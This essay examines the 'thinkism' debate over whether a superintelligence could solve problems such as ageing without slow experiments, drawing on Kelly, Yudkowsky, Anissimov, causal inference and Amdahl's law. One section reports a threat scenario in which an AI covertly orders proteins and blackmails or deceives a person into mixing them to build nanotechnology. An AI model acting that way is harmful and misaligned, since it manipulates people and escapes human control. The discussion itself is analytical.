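# Can a superintelligence solve hard scientific problems by reasoning alone? The "thinkism" debate on ageing and experiment

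## Kelly's "thinkism" argument and the first replies

Thinkism is the belief that enough intelligence can solve problems without waiting for experiments. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of the technology magazine Wired, named the belief in *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on his blog The Technium that argued against it. His chief example was ageing. Some futurists expected a superintelligence (an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work) to cure cancer, heart disease and old age within a few years of its arrival. Kelly replied that such an AI would have to wait for experiments on living things to finish, as human scientists do. The debate has continued since, because the answer bears on how soon AI could bring new medicines and how quickly a hostile AI could build something dangerous.

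The expectation Kelly attacked came from ideas about the "Singularity", the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge's word for the arrival of minds greater than human ones. People can try out an action in their heads before they try it in the world. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, argued that machines able to run such simulations much faster would bring a change as great as the one that separates humans from other animals. Futurists added the idea of an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI ability, which the statistician I. J. Good had proposed. As the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky summarises it in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a sufficiently advanced machine builds a smarter version of itself, which builds a smarter one again, until the result vastly exceeds human intelligence. Some people had a personal stake in these ideas. By Kelly's account, the inventor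 Ray Kurzweil was taking 250 pills a day in the hope of living to 97, which would carry him to 2045, when he expected machines to cure death.

### The proteins that came by post

Kelly quoted a one-sentence scenario in which a smarter-than-human AI absorbs all the unused computing power on the internet within hours. In a few more hours it solves the protein folding problem, learning what shape a chain of amino acids will fold into, and so can design proteins to order. It emails rush orders to a dozen online laboratories that make short proteins. Two days later a courier delivers a set of proteins that, once mixed, assemble themselves into a tiny device that responds to sound. The device builds more advanced nanotechnology, meaning machinery on the scale of molecules.

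Kelly attributed the passage to "Singularitans" and linked it to an essay called *Why Work Toward the Singularity?* on the website of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a Californian research group now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The LessWrong Wiki's *Singularity paper*, a planning page for an article, lists that essay among Yudkowsky's own writings. The essay was probably several years old when Kelly found it. Its companion piece, *What is the Singularity?*, which survives in a 2010 repost, gives the speed of computer chips as around 2GHz and still rising exponentially. Desktop chips reached 2GHz in 2001 and their clock speeds stalled in the middle of the decade, so a date of about 2002 fits. The companion piece also describes an AI absorbing much of the computing power on "the then-current Internet", which is nearly the wording Kelly quoted.

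The idea goes back at least to June 1999, when Yudkowsky discussed it on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for technological optimists. He reckoned that one could email a DNA sequence to somebody who posts back the DNA, and have it in a protein synthesiser in about a week, or sooner if an AI paid for overnight delivery. In another message in the same discussion, he wrote that he was no specialist in nanotechnology and did not know how plausible it all was, but that as far as he could tell "our current hardware plus the right information equals fast infrastructure". Yudkowsky's *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2006) gives a fuller version, in which the AI orders DNA and pays, blackmails or fools a human into mixing the vials. The process takes, "imaginably", about a week.

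Kelly objects to the phrase "the right information". The AI in the scenario uses laboratories only to manufacture the proteins it orders. The two days are delivery time, and the proteins work without anyone running a test, getting a baffling result and placing a second order.

Some of the scenario's appeal came from arithmetic about speed. A human neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a chip of the period ran at two billion cycles a second, and *What is the Singularity?* treats a million-fold speed-up in thinking as the minimum that physics should allow. At that rate, a year of thinking would take 31 seconds, and thinking for as long as the time from Socrates to the present would take under 22 hours. Faster thinking doesn't change calendar time, which is time as measured in the outside world. A two-day delivery would still take two days, but the mind would experience the wait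 as nearly 5,500 years. The same essay rates speed as probably unimportant compared with better thinking. Later arguments often leave out this distinction.

### Kelly's case, step by step

Kelly traced the mistake to "a confusion between intelligence and work". He found it in one remark in the institute's essay, that even humans could probably solve the remaining difficulties given hundreds of years to think about them. That is a slender peg, since a civilisation with hundreds of years to spare would presumably do some experiments as well. His argument does not depend on it, though. It runs as follows:

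1. No intelligence can work out how the human body ages by reading all the existing scientific literature and contemplating it, because the literature does not hold enough of the right data.
2. The missing data can come only from experiments, and from a great many of them. Thinking about what the data might turn out to be does not supply them.
3. Experiments on living things take calendar time. They need days at the least, often months or years, and nobody can speed up the metabolism of the cell under study.
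4. A computer simulation of a cell can run much faster than a cell, but researchers still have to test it against real cells, at the pace of real cells.
5. A superintelligence will therefore speed up discovery, perhaps greatly, without making it instant.

The claims about slow cells and about checking simulations are the strongest part of the argument, because they rest on how biology works and hold however clever the experimenter is. The opening claim about the literature is much less secure, because Kelly doesn't say how anyone could know what a far better reader would find there. He offers an analogy from physics, saying that without a collider even physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new about subatomic particles. For biology, he names two things that he says thinking will never discover, which are how the cell ages and how telomeres (the caps on the ends of chromosomes)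 "fall off". The telomere example weakens his case, because a biologist predicted their shortening by reasoning before experiments showed it. In 1971 Alexey Olovnikov, a Soviet biologist, reasoned from what was already known about the copying of DNA that chromosomes must lose a little of their ends each time a cell divides. Laboratory work confirmed the shortening in ageing human cells in 1990, nearly two decades later.

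Kelly's conclusion is also narrower than the essay's tone suggests. He denies that discoveries will arrive in the minute, hour, day or year in which a smarter-than-human AI appears, but he does not say how many years they will take. His argument is consistent with a wait of five years or fifty, yet only a wait closer to fifty would justify his advice to the reader, "you can relax".

Kelly concedes a great deal about AI itself. He sees nothing in the universe that would prevent a machine as smart as a human, and he thinks a smarter one is probable. He thinks it quite possible that one will emerge well before 2045, and his bet in 2008 was that Google would make it. He has "no doubt" that it would accelerate science, and he expects it to ask questions that no human would. A few months later, in *A New Kind of Mind*, Kelly (2009) wrote that it was hard to imagine anything that would change everything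 as much as cheap AI that learns and improves itself, and that it would be hundreds of times more disruptive than electrification.

In a second, undated essay, *The Thinkism Fallacy*, Kelly repeats much of this nearly word for word and adds an attack on IQ. He formally defines thinkism as the fallacy that greater intelligence alone can solve problems. He thinks clever people fall for it because they credit their success to their cleverness, and so assume that being cleverer would make them more successful at everything. The most innovative work in science, he says, often comes from people who are more imaginative than their smartest colleagues, or who just keep repeating an experiment until it works. He argues that intelligence also needs imagination, perseverance, intuition, data, experience and context, and suggests that humans can supply these once machine intelligence has become a commodity.

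This weakens the case, because a superintelligence that beat the best humans at nearly all intellectual work would also have imagination, and software does not obviously lack perseverance. But a mind cannot produce data or experience of the world by thinking alone, and Kelly's 2008 essay already focused on these.

### Anissimov's two questions

Michael Anissimov, a futurist and former media director of the Singularity Institute, replied at length in *Think Twice* (2013). He reduced the dispute to two questions: how hard it is for a given mind to reach a given conclusion from given data, and whether experiments can go faster than humans are used to.

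On data, Anissimov argues that every conclusion requires some minimum of information, but that a more intelligent or more specialised mind needs less. He uses face recognition as an example. In one study, half the participants recognised Napoleon in a picture of six by seven pixels, about 168 bits. The neuroscientist Pawan Sinha found that people could pick out 75% of the faces in a set of images of only 12 by 14 pixels. Anissimov suggests that a mind equally good at processing scientific data might draw conclusions from similarly little information.

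The example proves less than he wants because the people who recognised Napoleon already knew Napoleon's face. Somebody who knows 5,000 faces needs in principle only about 12 bits to single one out, so 168 bits is ample. Ageing research is different because the right answer may not be on anyone's list of candidates. His second argument is stronger. He points out that the scientific method made every new observation more valuable, and that people lived for millennia without it. He suggests that other principles of good thinking, just as powerful and simple, may still be undiscovered. He also lists inventions, including the hot-air balloon, that people could have made centuries earlier. He concludes that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one learns from a thousand, though this ratio is an illustration that he doesn't support with measurements.

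Anissimov also disputes Kelly's assumption that somebody must understand how cells age before anyone can cure ageing. He argues that it might be enough to repair damage and clear out chemical junk faster than they build up, as a mechanic can keep a car on the road without a theory of rust. He thinks present biological knowledge might even suffice for such therapies, but admits that no human can tell. Kelly's assumption is a real gap in his argument. However, somebody would still have to treat living bodies and see whether the repairs worked, which would be slow.

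Anissimov proposes four ways to speed up experiments: run each one faster, run it more efficiently, run many in parallel, and start with the most useful ones. Chemists might build reaction networks that imitate a cell's processes but run faster than the cell. Better sensors might get as much information from ten cells as researchers now get from a million. Instead of dropping weights from a tower, a physicist could drop a cell-sized grain of diamond inside a microscopic vacuum chamber and repeat the test thousands of times. For parallel work, he cites a machine that already existed, which tested 1,536 compounds at once using 23 nanolitres of each, and he imagines warehouses full of them.

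How much this helps depends on how many of the experiments are serial, meaning that each depends on the result of the last. A thousand one-year experiments run side by side take one year, while ten run in series take ten years. Warehouses help enormously with parallel experiments, but a series gets faster only if each experiment is shorter or fewer are needed. The choice of experiments is therefore the most interesting item on Anissimov's list, because it is the one where intelligence might reduce the number of experiments in the series.

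Other parts of his reply don't answer Kelly's argument. He writes that a superintelligence's calendar might run in microseconds instead of months, and that human calendar time would mean no more to it than "squirrel time" means to people. But thinking ten million times faster does not make a cell divide any sooner. To a mind that fast, a three-day cell culture would seem to last about 80,000 years. He also becomes more confident as he goes on. Halfway through, he insists that nobody can say with high confidence whether superintelligence will bring indefinite lifespans, but by the end he writes that superintelligent scientists will "predictably" outrun calendar time and far outpace human ones.

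He grants Kelly's central point, writing that experiments are "certainly necessary" and that models of the world will need physical tests. But he expects that once somebody has verified part of a model, the AI can simulate that part at millions of times its natural speed without further experiments, much as engineers now calculate a bridge instead of building trial versions. Kelly could accept all of this. The remaining question between them is how many slow checks a problem like ageing requires and how many of those must be done in sequence, and in 2013 neither man had a figure for either.

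### Three claims under one name

People who argue about thinkism conflate three claims: that reasoning needs no new data, that reasoning greatly reduces the data needed, and that faster thinking shortens the calendar time of discovery. The second and third can each be true without the other. An AI might need every experiment that humans would and still finish sooner, because it analyses each result in seconds and never leaves a laboratory idle. Or it might need a tenth as many experiments and save hardly any time, if one of them is a twenty-year trial.

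Kelly's definition of thinkism fits only the claim that reasoning needs no new data, which few people defend. Anissimov rejects that claim, apart from an aside that present knowledge might be enough to repair ageing bodies. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also rejects it in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), which lists the need for data and the slowness of the outside world among the limits on what intelligence can do. Yudkowsky's early scenario comes closest to the claim, since nobody in it tests anything. His later position, in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its online supplement, both written with Nate Soares, relies on a list of substitutes for slow experiments, which supports doing fewer and faster tests more than doing none. One part of that supplement, *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, notes that scientists have predicted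 many inventions decades or centuries before anyone built them. That is true, but it is much easier to foresee that a machine is possible than to design one that works the first time.

They disagree more sharply about whether reasoning greatly reduces the data needed. Yudkowsky and Soares hold the strongest form of this claim, and Anissimov holds one nearly as strong. Amodei accepts it with reservations. Kelly never addresses it directly, but his insistence on "tons and tons of data" and many generations of experiments suggests he thinks reasoning would save little data in the study of living things.

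All of them, including Kelly, accept that a superintelligence would shorten the time discovery takes, but they differ over how much. Kelly says only that the rate will "hopefully be significantly accelerated". Amodei expects AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, roughly a tenfold speedup. In the scenario from the early 2000s, discovery would take a few days.

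## What can be inferred from data already in hand

Yudkowsky's best-known argument that a great mind needs very little data is a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008). In a world where the average IQ is 140, the stars start to flicker at one bit per second. After about seven weeks, astronomers have 4,194,304 bits, which seem to encode a picture. A second and a third picture follow at ten-year intervals, and scientists spend the time between them thinking. By the third picture, they have a good theory of the senders' universe, which has five dimensions of space. They eventually persuade the senders to give them internet access, and escape into that universe before anyone there suspects anything.

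### The apple and the webcam

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein wasted nearly all the evidence his senses gave him. He writes that a superintelligence with a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory that gravity is the curvature of space and time, after three video frames of a falling apple. One frame might be enough if it also showed how grass bends under its own weight. He claims only that the AI would seriously consider the theory, possibly ranking it below Newton's.

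He also states some limits on inference. One more bit of data cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability, repeated data adds nothing, and a bit uncorrelated with a quantity carries no information about it. His ideal reasoner follows Solomonoff induction, a mathematical method that starts with every hypothesis a computer could run, gives simpler ones more weight, and adjusts the weights after each observation. No real machine could carry it out, but he uses it to argue that the upper limit on inference is very far above human performance.

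A webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels holds about 7.4 million bits before compression, and a few thousand bits would probably be enough to write down the equations of general relativity. The difficulty in inferring those equations from the frame is that hardly any of its bits have anything to do with gravity.

A computational physicist who writes as titotal pressed this objection in 2023. If the video shows two apples dropping side by side, they appear to fall in parallel, although under Newton's theory they attract each other. For two 100-gram apples half a metre apart, the attraction is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, which would move each apple by roughly a nanometre in ten seconds. (titotal's figures for the motion are about ten times too small, but this doesn't affect the argument.) A light breeze pushes several billion times harder. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between lead balls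 in the 1790s, but he needed balls of about 160 kilograms, a delicate torsion balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. An observer who had never heard of the Earth would, if anything, count the two apples as evidence against universal attraction. To keep the idea, it would have to suppose that something about 10²⁵ times heavier than an apple was out of shot.

The video also fits other explanations. The ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or the camera might be aboard an accelerating rocket. The video doesn't show whether gravity weakens with distance, let alone by what rule. titotal illustrated the essay with pictures of an apple and some grass, then revealed that both were computer graphics made by software that contained neither Newton's law of gravity nor Einstein's.

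Some of titotal's objections have good answers. The rocket is an awkward example for titotal, because Einstein started from the same equivalence between gravity and acceleration. An inverse-square law is also a natural guess for a mind that knows space has three dimensions, since anything that spreads out evenly from a point thins out at that rate. The video doesn't favour Newton's theory over Einstein's, and a mind as comfortable with curved geometry as people are with straight lines might not treat Newton's as the default, as titotal does. But much of the appeal of Einstein's theory is that it reconciles gravity with what physicists had learned about light and motion, and an AI with only three frames of video would not have that knowledge.

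A short calculation shows how closely the two theories agree here. Near the surface of a body of mass *M* and radius *r*, the relativistic corrections to Newtonian gravity are of the order of *GM/rc²*, where *G* is the gravitational constant and *c* the speed of light. For the Earth:

*GM/rc²* = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 5.97 × 10²⁴) ÷ (6.37 × 10⁶ × 9.0 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹⁰

That is a little under one part in a billion. *Post-Newtonian particle physics in curved spacetime* (2018) gives the same figure, and says the Sun's contribution is about 15 times larger and the Galaxy's about 2,000 times larger. These larger contributions don't make the effect easier to detect with a webcam, because the camera, the apple and the ground all fall through the larger fields together, and under general relativity only local differences are observable.

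At 30 frames a second, three frames span a fifteenth of a second, during which an apple dropped from rest falls 2.2 centimetres. A fractional correction of 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ changes that distance by about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, less than the width of an atom. If each pixel covers a millimetre, the effect is around 65 million times smaller than a pixel. Even with a perfect camera, the AI would mistake the discrepancy for a slightly different strength of gravity, because it has no independent knowledge of how strong the Earth's gravity is.

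People have detected relativistic effects on Earth with instruments they built for the purpose. Relativistic corrections to the geoid, the surface that mean sea level follows, can reach about a centimetre according to *Towards exact relativistic theory of Earth's geoid undulation* (2014), and modern surveying can detect that. Clocks run faster at greater heights, and *A lab-based test of the gravitational redshift with a miniature clock network* (2022) cites a measurement of this effect across a roughly millimetre-sized cloud of atoms. Over a millimetre of height, clock rates differ by about one part in 10¹⁹.

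Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, makes the consequence exact:

P(Einstein | video) / P(Newton | video) = [P(video | Einstein) / P(video | Newton)] × [P(Einstein) / P(Newton)]

The two theories predict the same video to within a fraction of an atom's width, so the term in square brackets that compares their predictions is almost exactly 1. The AI should therefore give the two theories almost the same odds after seeing the apple as it did before. This follows from Yudkowsky's own rule about data with no correlation. A vast mind may well have general relativity on its list of theories, as he says, but it would also have a great many others, and three frames would give it no grounds to build anything that depended on any one of them.

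His story supports the same conclusion. After years of work on the first picture, the scientists still have two leading theories. One treats the picture as a projection from a five-dimensional space, and the other as a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change according to fixed rules. They can't decide between the two until the second picture arrives, and the third forces a major revision of the winning theory. Later, before the humans design anything to work in the senders' world, they read the senders' physics papers, which give them the results of experiments others have run.

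### When the data fit more than one theory

The scientists in the story faced underdetermination, which means that the available data fit several theories equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of someone who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. They can't have bought six oranges, but they could have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. Nobody can work out which from the total alone, but looking in the bag would settle it. Similarly, infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, and although each new point rules out infinitely many of them, infinitely many remain.

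The philosopher Larry Laudan replied that people make too much of this, because most of the curves are absurd and a logically possible theory need not be reasonable. Scientists rule out theories using principles of good reasoning, such as a preference for simplicity. A superintelligence would presumably have better principles. Laudan's reply is strong against the view that evidence never settles anything, but it helps less with choosing between two reasonable theories.

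When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier assumed that the theory was right and that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. Astronomers found that planet, Neptune, in 1846. Mercury's orbit was also off, by about 43 arcseconds a century (titotal says 38), and astronomers again proposed a hidden planet, which they named Vulcan. Vulcan doesn't exist, and Newton's theory was at fault. The inference was sensible both times, but astronomers needed telescope observations to find out that it was right about Uranus and wrong about Mercury. However, the Mercury data had been in print for decades when Einstein's theory explained them, so in that case scientists lacked an idea rather than data.

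Sometimes no possible evidence could decide between two hypotheses. Newton's mechanics, for example, predicts the same observations whether the whole universe is at rest or drifting at a constant speed. In medicine, when rival hypotheses fit the existing data equally well, the right new observation would usually decide between them.

A neural network can make accurate predictions without learning the right theory. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on simulated orbits until it could accurately predict the paths of planets, even in solar systems it had not seen. The simulations used Newton's laws, so a network that had learned those laws should have easily learned to predict the forces on the planets. To test this, the researchers gave it a small amount of extra training on forces. The law of gravity implied by its answers was nonsensical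 and differed between samples of solar systems.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) showed in *From Kepler to Newton* that changing the network's assumptions, rather than its data, could be enough for it to represent Newton's forces. The original network had sorted positions into 7,000 numbered bins per coordinate and had to learn which bins were neighbours. The researchers fed in positions as continuous numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. Given a long stretch of each orbit, the new network fitted ellipses, as Johannes Kepler had done. When they limited it to the last few positions, it developed an internal representation of Newton's forces, because in Newton's mechanics the next position depends only on the immediate past.

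Both sides of the thinkism debate can cite this result. The orbits alone did not determine the law, which is an example of underdetermination. But once the network had the right assumptions, it needed no new observations, and a superintelligence might be very good at finding such assumptions. The researchers, however, already knew which law they were looking for. Had they not known it, they would have had two networks that both predicted orbits well, and they would have needed a further test to choose between them.

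### Why watching cannot always replace intervening

In medicine, the theories that fit the existing data equally well are often about causes. Suppose that half of a group of 1,000 people have a high blood level of a substance that doctors use as a marker. Over some period, 30% of the people with a high level die, compared with 10% of the rest, so overall mortality is 20%. A company has a drug that removes the marker completely, and the question is how many lives the drug would save.

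| | Deaths among the 500 with a high level | Deaths among the 500 with a low level | Total deaths if everyone has the marker removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The marker causes the extra deaths | 150 | 50 | 100 |
| Hidden damage raises the marker and causes the extra deaths | 150 | 50 | 200 |

If the marker causes the extra deaths, the drug halves mortality, from 20% to 10%. If hidden damage causes both the marker and the extra deaths, mortality stays at 20% and the drug is useless. The drug might even do harm, because the body could be making the substance as a defence against the damage. Records of who had the marker and who died are identical in every case. A million more records of the same kind would make the 30% and 10% figures more precise, but wouldn't show which explanation is right. Intervention, which means changing something to see what follows, would show this if researchers treated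 a random half of the group and counted the deaths in each half.

This matters for ageing because many things change at once as a body ages. Almost any of these changes will correlate with death, whether the change is a cause, a consequence or a defence.

Better reasoning can still get some of these answers out of existing records, because inheritance sometimes works like a randomised experiment. Suppose a gene variant raises the share of people with a high level of the marker from 50% to 60%. Children inherit one version or the other more or less at random, so carriers should have no more hidden damage than anyone else. If the marker itself causes the deaths, mortality among carriers will be 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 10% = 22%, against 20% in everyone else. It will be 20% in both groups if hidden damage is the cause. About 6,500 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference,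 and several research projects already hold genetic and medical records on hundreds of thousands of people.

Studies of this kind have changed medical opinion. People with high levels of HDL, the so-called good cholesterol, have fewer heart attacks, but people born with a variant that raises HDL have about as many as everyone else. Inherited variants that affect LDL, the "bad" kind, supported the view that it causes heart disease. Knowledge of mechanisms can also settle a question. Researchers established that smoking causes lung cancer without randomly assigning people to a lifetime of it, by using population records, the chemistry of smoke, animal tests, and the falling risk of people who gave up.

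A superintelligence could presumably search the world's records for thousands of unnoticed natural experiments. This supports the claim that reasoning can greatly reduce the need for new data. But the method works only if the genetic variant affects survival through the marker and by no other route, which somebody has to establish separately. It measures the effect of a slightly different level from birth, whereas a patient would start treatment at 70. It also covers only changes that occur naturally, which excludes the effects of drugs not yet invented.

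### Could the known laws of physics replace experiments?

A bolder argument starts from the fact that physicists already know the relevant laws, which an AI could read in a textbook instead of deriving from observations. A living body consists of electrons and atomic nuclei, and the equations for these at everyday energies would fit on a postcard. On this view, an experiment is just an easier way to get a result that a mind with enough computing power could calculate.

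The calculation is prohibitively large. Quantum mechanics describes a group of electrons by assigning a number to every possible joint arrangement of them. On a crude grid with ten points in each direction, one electron has 1,000 possible positions, two have a million joint arrangements, and *N* have 10³ᴺ. A water molecule, with ten electrons, needs 10³⁰ numbers. A sodium atom and a chlorine atom, the basic unit of table salt, have 28 electrons between them and need 10⁸⁴, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

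Chemists avoid this with approximations. In one standard method, computing time grows with the cube of the number of electrons, and in a more accurate one with the fourth power, so a system ten times larger takes 1,000 or 10,000 times as long. For big molecules, they usually leave out the electrons and treat atoms as balls connected by springs. Even that is far too slow for a whole cell. A human cell has around 10¹⁴ atoms, and the simulation has to advance in steps of about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), so a single day takes nearly 10²⁰ steps. At 1,000 operations per atom per step, a machine doing 10¹⁸ operations a second would need about 270 billion years to simulate that day.

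A superintelligence would look for shortcuts, and good ones exist. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, gets most of them right without simulating the folding. Predicting the shape of any possible protein may be intractable, but evolution has favoured proteins that fold reliably, and those are easier. Quantum computers could in principle handle interacting electrons with far less computation. The amount of computation required is therefore a weak basis for saying what will never be possible. But AlphaFold learned its shortcut from a huge collection of structures that experimenters had measured, and learned models of whole cells also depend on laboratory data. Such models use data to avoid calculation, so they don't support the argument from physical law, which needs calculation to replace the data.

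Faster computers can't supply the starting state that a simulation needs. The laws of physics describe how one arrangement of atoms turns into the next, but not which arrangement is in a particular patient's liver. The same laws permit dogs, oak trees and lifeless planets, and nobody could deduce from them alone that dogs exist. Recording the position of every atom in one cell, to the nearest atom's width, would take nearly 700 terabytes, and a human body has some 30 trillion cells. Most methods of counting a cell's molecules also destroy the cell, so the arrangement is gone by the time the count is done.

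Biologists don't need to track every atom. Engineers design steam turbines from temperature and pressure, ignoring individual molecules, because they know which few quantities matter. For ageing, nobody yet has an agreed list of those quantities, and the postcard doesn't contain one. A superintelligence might work out a good list from far fewer measurements than human scientists would need, but it would still need some.

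### Chaos, and the reply from control

Even excellent measurements would not allow every kind of prediction. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that chaos puts a ceiling on forecasting for any intelligence. In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially. If the error at the start is δ, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches Δ, the forecast lasts for

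*T* = *τ* ln(Δ/δ)

where *τ* is the error-growth time, in which an error grows by a factor of about 2.7. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely makes δ a thousand times smaller, and ln(1,000) is 6.9. The reward for the enormous improvement is about seven more error-growth times of forecast.

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) calculates that the uncertainty in the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a round bumper, so an error the size of an atom becomes as large as a bumper after 12 bounces. A thousandfold gain in precision would extend the prediction by between four and five bounces. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from knowing the ball's position and speed exactly, so intelligence cannot remove this limit on prediction.

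Weather is the classic case, and recent results have surprised both sides. By one older estimate, forecasting weather purely from past records would have required about 10³⁰ years of data. AI models trained on about 40 years of records now beat the best physics-based models on many measures. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trace much of this success to the absence of small, fast motions from the training data. The models learn how those motions affect large weather systems on average, without inheriting their rapidly growing errors. When the researchers ran one well-known model, Pangu-Weather, in steps of one hour instead of 24, errors grew much more like those in physics-based simulations, and forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days instead of 9.3. A theoretical estimate of how much data a problem needs can therefore be wrong by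 a factor of more than 10²⁸ if it assumes an unnecessary method. Claims that ageing must require a certain number of experiments could be wrong for the same reason.

It is less clear whether AI can also break the traditional two-week limit. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) adjusted the starting conditions of 732 forecasts for 2020, made with another AI weather model, GraphCast, until each matched the weather that followed. Errors at ten days fell by 86%. In a smaller set that they optimised over 32 days, the forecasts kept some skill up to 33 days. When they put the same starting conditions into Pangu-Weather, the improvement peaked at 21%, at four days, so part of the adjustment was evidently compensating for GraphCast's own errors. The long forecasts show that suitable starting conditions exist for GraphCast, but finding them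 required knowing the later weather, and how to find them in advance is an open question.

Chaos is a poor objection to a cure for ageing. Heninger and Johnson point out that the statistics of a chaotic system can be predictable even when its details are not. Genetically identical worms in the same dish die at very different ages, but their average lifespan is fairly similar from one dish to the next. A treatment only needs to raise the average lifespan, which doesn't require predicting when a particular patient will die.

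*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* was also posted on the forum LessWrong, where a commenter replied more generally that an agent that can control a system doesn't need to predict it far ahead. Good pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, aim it up a ramp that returns it to them, and keep it away from the bumpers. Heninger concedes in the essay that professionals play this way. Fusion engineers hold chaotic plasma in place with fast, fairly simple feedback. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that if the argument from chaos worked, it would also show that humans cannot carry out plans.

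This convincingly answers the claim that chaos would keep a superintelligence weak. It gives much less support to the idea that reasoning can do without new data, because control works by measuring the system, acting on it and measuring again. The pinball player has to wait for the ball to come back down the ramp, and a doctor adjusting a treatment has to wait to see how the patient responds.

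## How much faster research goes when thinking speeds up

However fast a doctor thinks, the patient takes just as long to respond, and this limits how much sooner the work can finish. The formula for the limit comes from computing. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share out between them. Amdahl's law, as engineers now know it, is the rule that speeding up one part of a process cannot save more time than that part took. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which applies the law to people working with AI agents, gives it as

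*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*)

where *p* is the share of the work that goes faster, *N* is how many times faster it goes, and *S* is the speedup of the whole. However large *N* becomes, *S* never exceeds 1/(1 − *p*).

In a hypothetical 100-week biology project, scientists spend 50 weeks thinking (reading, planning, analysing, writing), 30 weeks handling samples and equipment, and 20 weeks waiting for cells or animals to grow.

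| | Thinking | Handling | Waiting | Total weeks | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 | 1 |
| Thinking 10 times faster | 5 | 30 | 20 | 55 | 1.8 |
| Thinking 100 times faster | 0.5 | 30 | 20 | 50.5 | 2.0 |
| Handling 25 times faster as well | 0.5 | 1.2 | 20 | 21.7 | 4.6 |
| Thinking and handling instant | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| Thinking 100 times faster, handling 25 times faster, waiting halved | 0.5 | 1.2 | 10 | 11.7 | 8.5 |

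Most of the benefit of faster thinking comes early. The first tenfold speedup saves 45 weeks, and the next saves four and a half. Anissimov's hypothetical mind, which thinks ten million times faster, would finish only half a week before one that thinks 100 times faster. Once thinking and handling are both quick, halving the wait saves more time than speeding up either of them further.

The law can mislead because it describes how long one project takes, not how many projects a laboratory can run. *The Novelty Bottleneck* notes a counterpart in computer science, Gustafson's law, which is about using extra processors to do more work in the same time. An institute that ran 1,000 of these projects side by side would get 1,000 results, though none in under 20 weeks. As with Anissimov's warehouses, this would not speed up experiments that must be done one after another.

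The law also assumes that the split between the parts is fixed. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) criticises this assumption in computer design, the law's original setting. In research, a better scientist might redesign the project so that it needed ten weeks of waiting instead of 20. Both sides of the thinkism debate can accept the arithmetic, but they disagree about how much intelligence can shorten the waiting.

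### An estimate for biomedical research

Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) replaced invented figures like these with published ones where they could in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* The team, based mainly at the Medical University of Vienna, divided a research project into nine tasks: reviewing existing knowledge, forming hypotheses, designing experiments, getting ethics approval and permits, running the experiments, analysing data, interpreting results, writing the manuscript, and publishing it. They classed running the experiments as physical and the other eight tasks as cognitive.

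They then searched five years of literature, up to March 2025, for reports of how much AI or laboratory automation had sped up research or similar work. They found 20 figures in 16 publications, most of them either below 3 times or very high. They used the lower group to choose a speed-up of 2 times for the AI of the time. For a much more advanced future AI, they used the upper group to choose 100 times for cognitive tasks and 25 times for physical tasks.

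The factor of 100 rests on three results, all of them computer work:

- An AI system called PaperQA2 wrote Wikipedia-style science articles in 8 minutes, where human editors reported needing 10 to 40 hours (75 to 300 times faster).
- A bioinformatics agent took 5 minutes over an analysis of gene activity that two university facilities put at 10 to 12 hours (120 to 140 times).
- A system called BioResearcher went from literature search to finished computational experiments in about 8 hours, against 7 to 14 weeks for people (150 to 300 times).

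Some of these figures count calendar time and others count working time. Seven weeks is 150 times as long as 8 hours only if every week counts as 168 hours, including nights and weekends. If a week counts as 40 working hours, BioResearcher's speedup is 35 to 70 times. The comparison with Wikipedia editors counts hours of work.

Hebenstreit and colleagues acknowledge that many of the physical figures have a different weakness, because they measure how many experiments a machine completes rather than how long each one takes. A robot chemist did 688 experiments in 8 days, about 40 times faster than a person who needs half a day for each. It did this by handling 16 samples at a time and working around the clock. Two of the other figures come from Emerald Cloud Lab, which runs experiments for remote customers. The company claims to produce publishable data 90 times faster, in 24 hours instead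 of three months. Yet it also reports that the average time to publication fell only from 1.96 years to one year. Amdahl's law would predict this if collecting data is only part of the work.

To combine the factors, the researchers use a version of Amdahl's law. They divide the time that AI can compress by the speedup and add the time that biology fixes. Their example is a 36-month project with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 of physical work, including 3 months of waiting that nothing can shorten:

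24/100 + 9/25 + 3 ≈ 3.6 months

The project goes ten times faster, and waiting rises from 8% of the total time to 83%. If both kinds of work speed up by a factor of 2, the project takes 19.5 months, which is 1.8 times faster.

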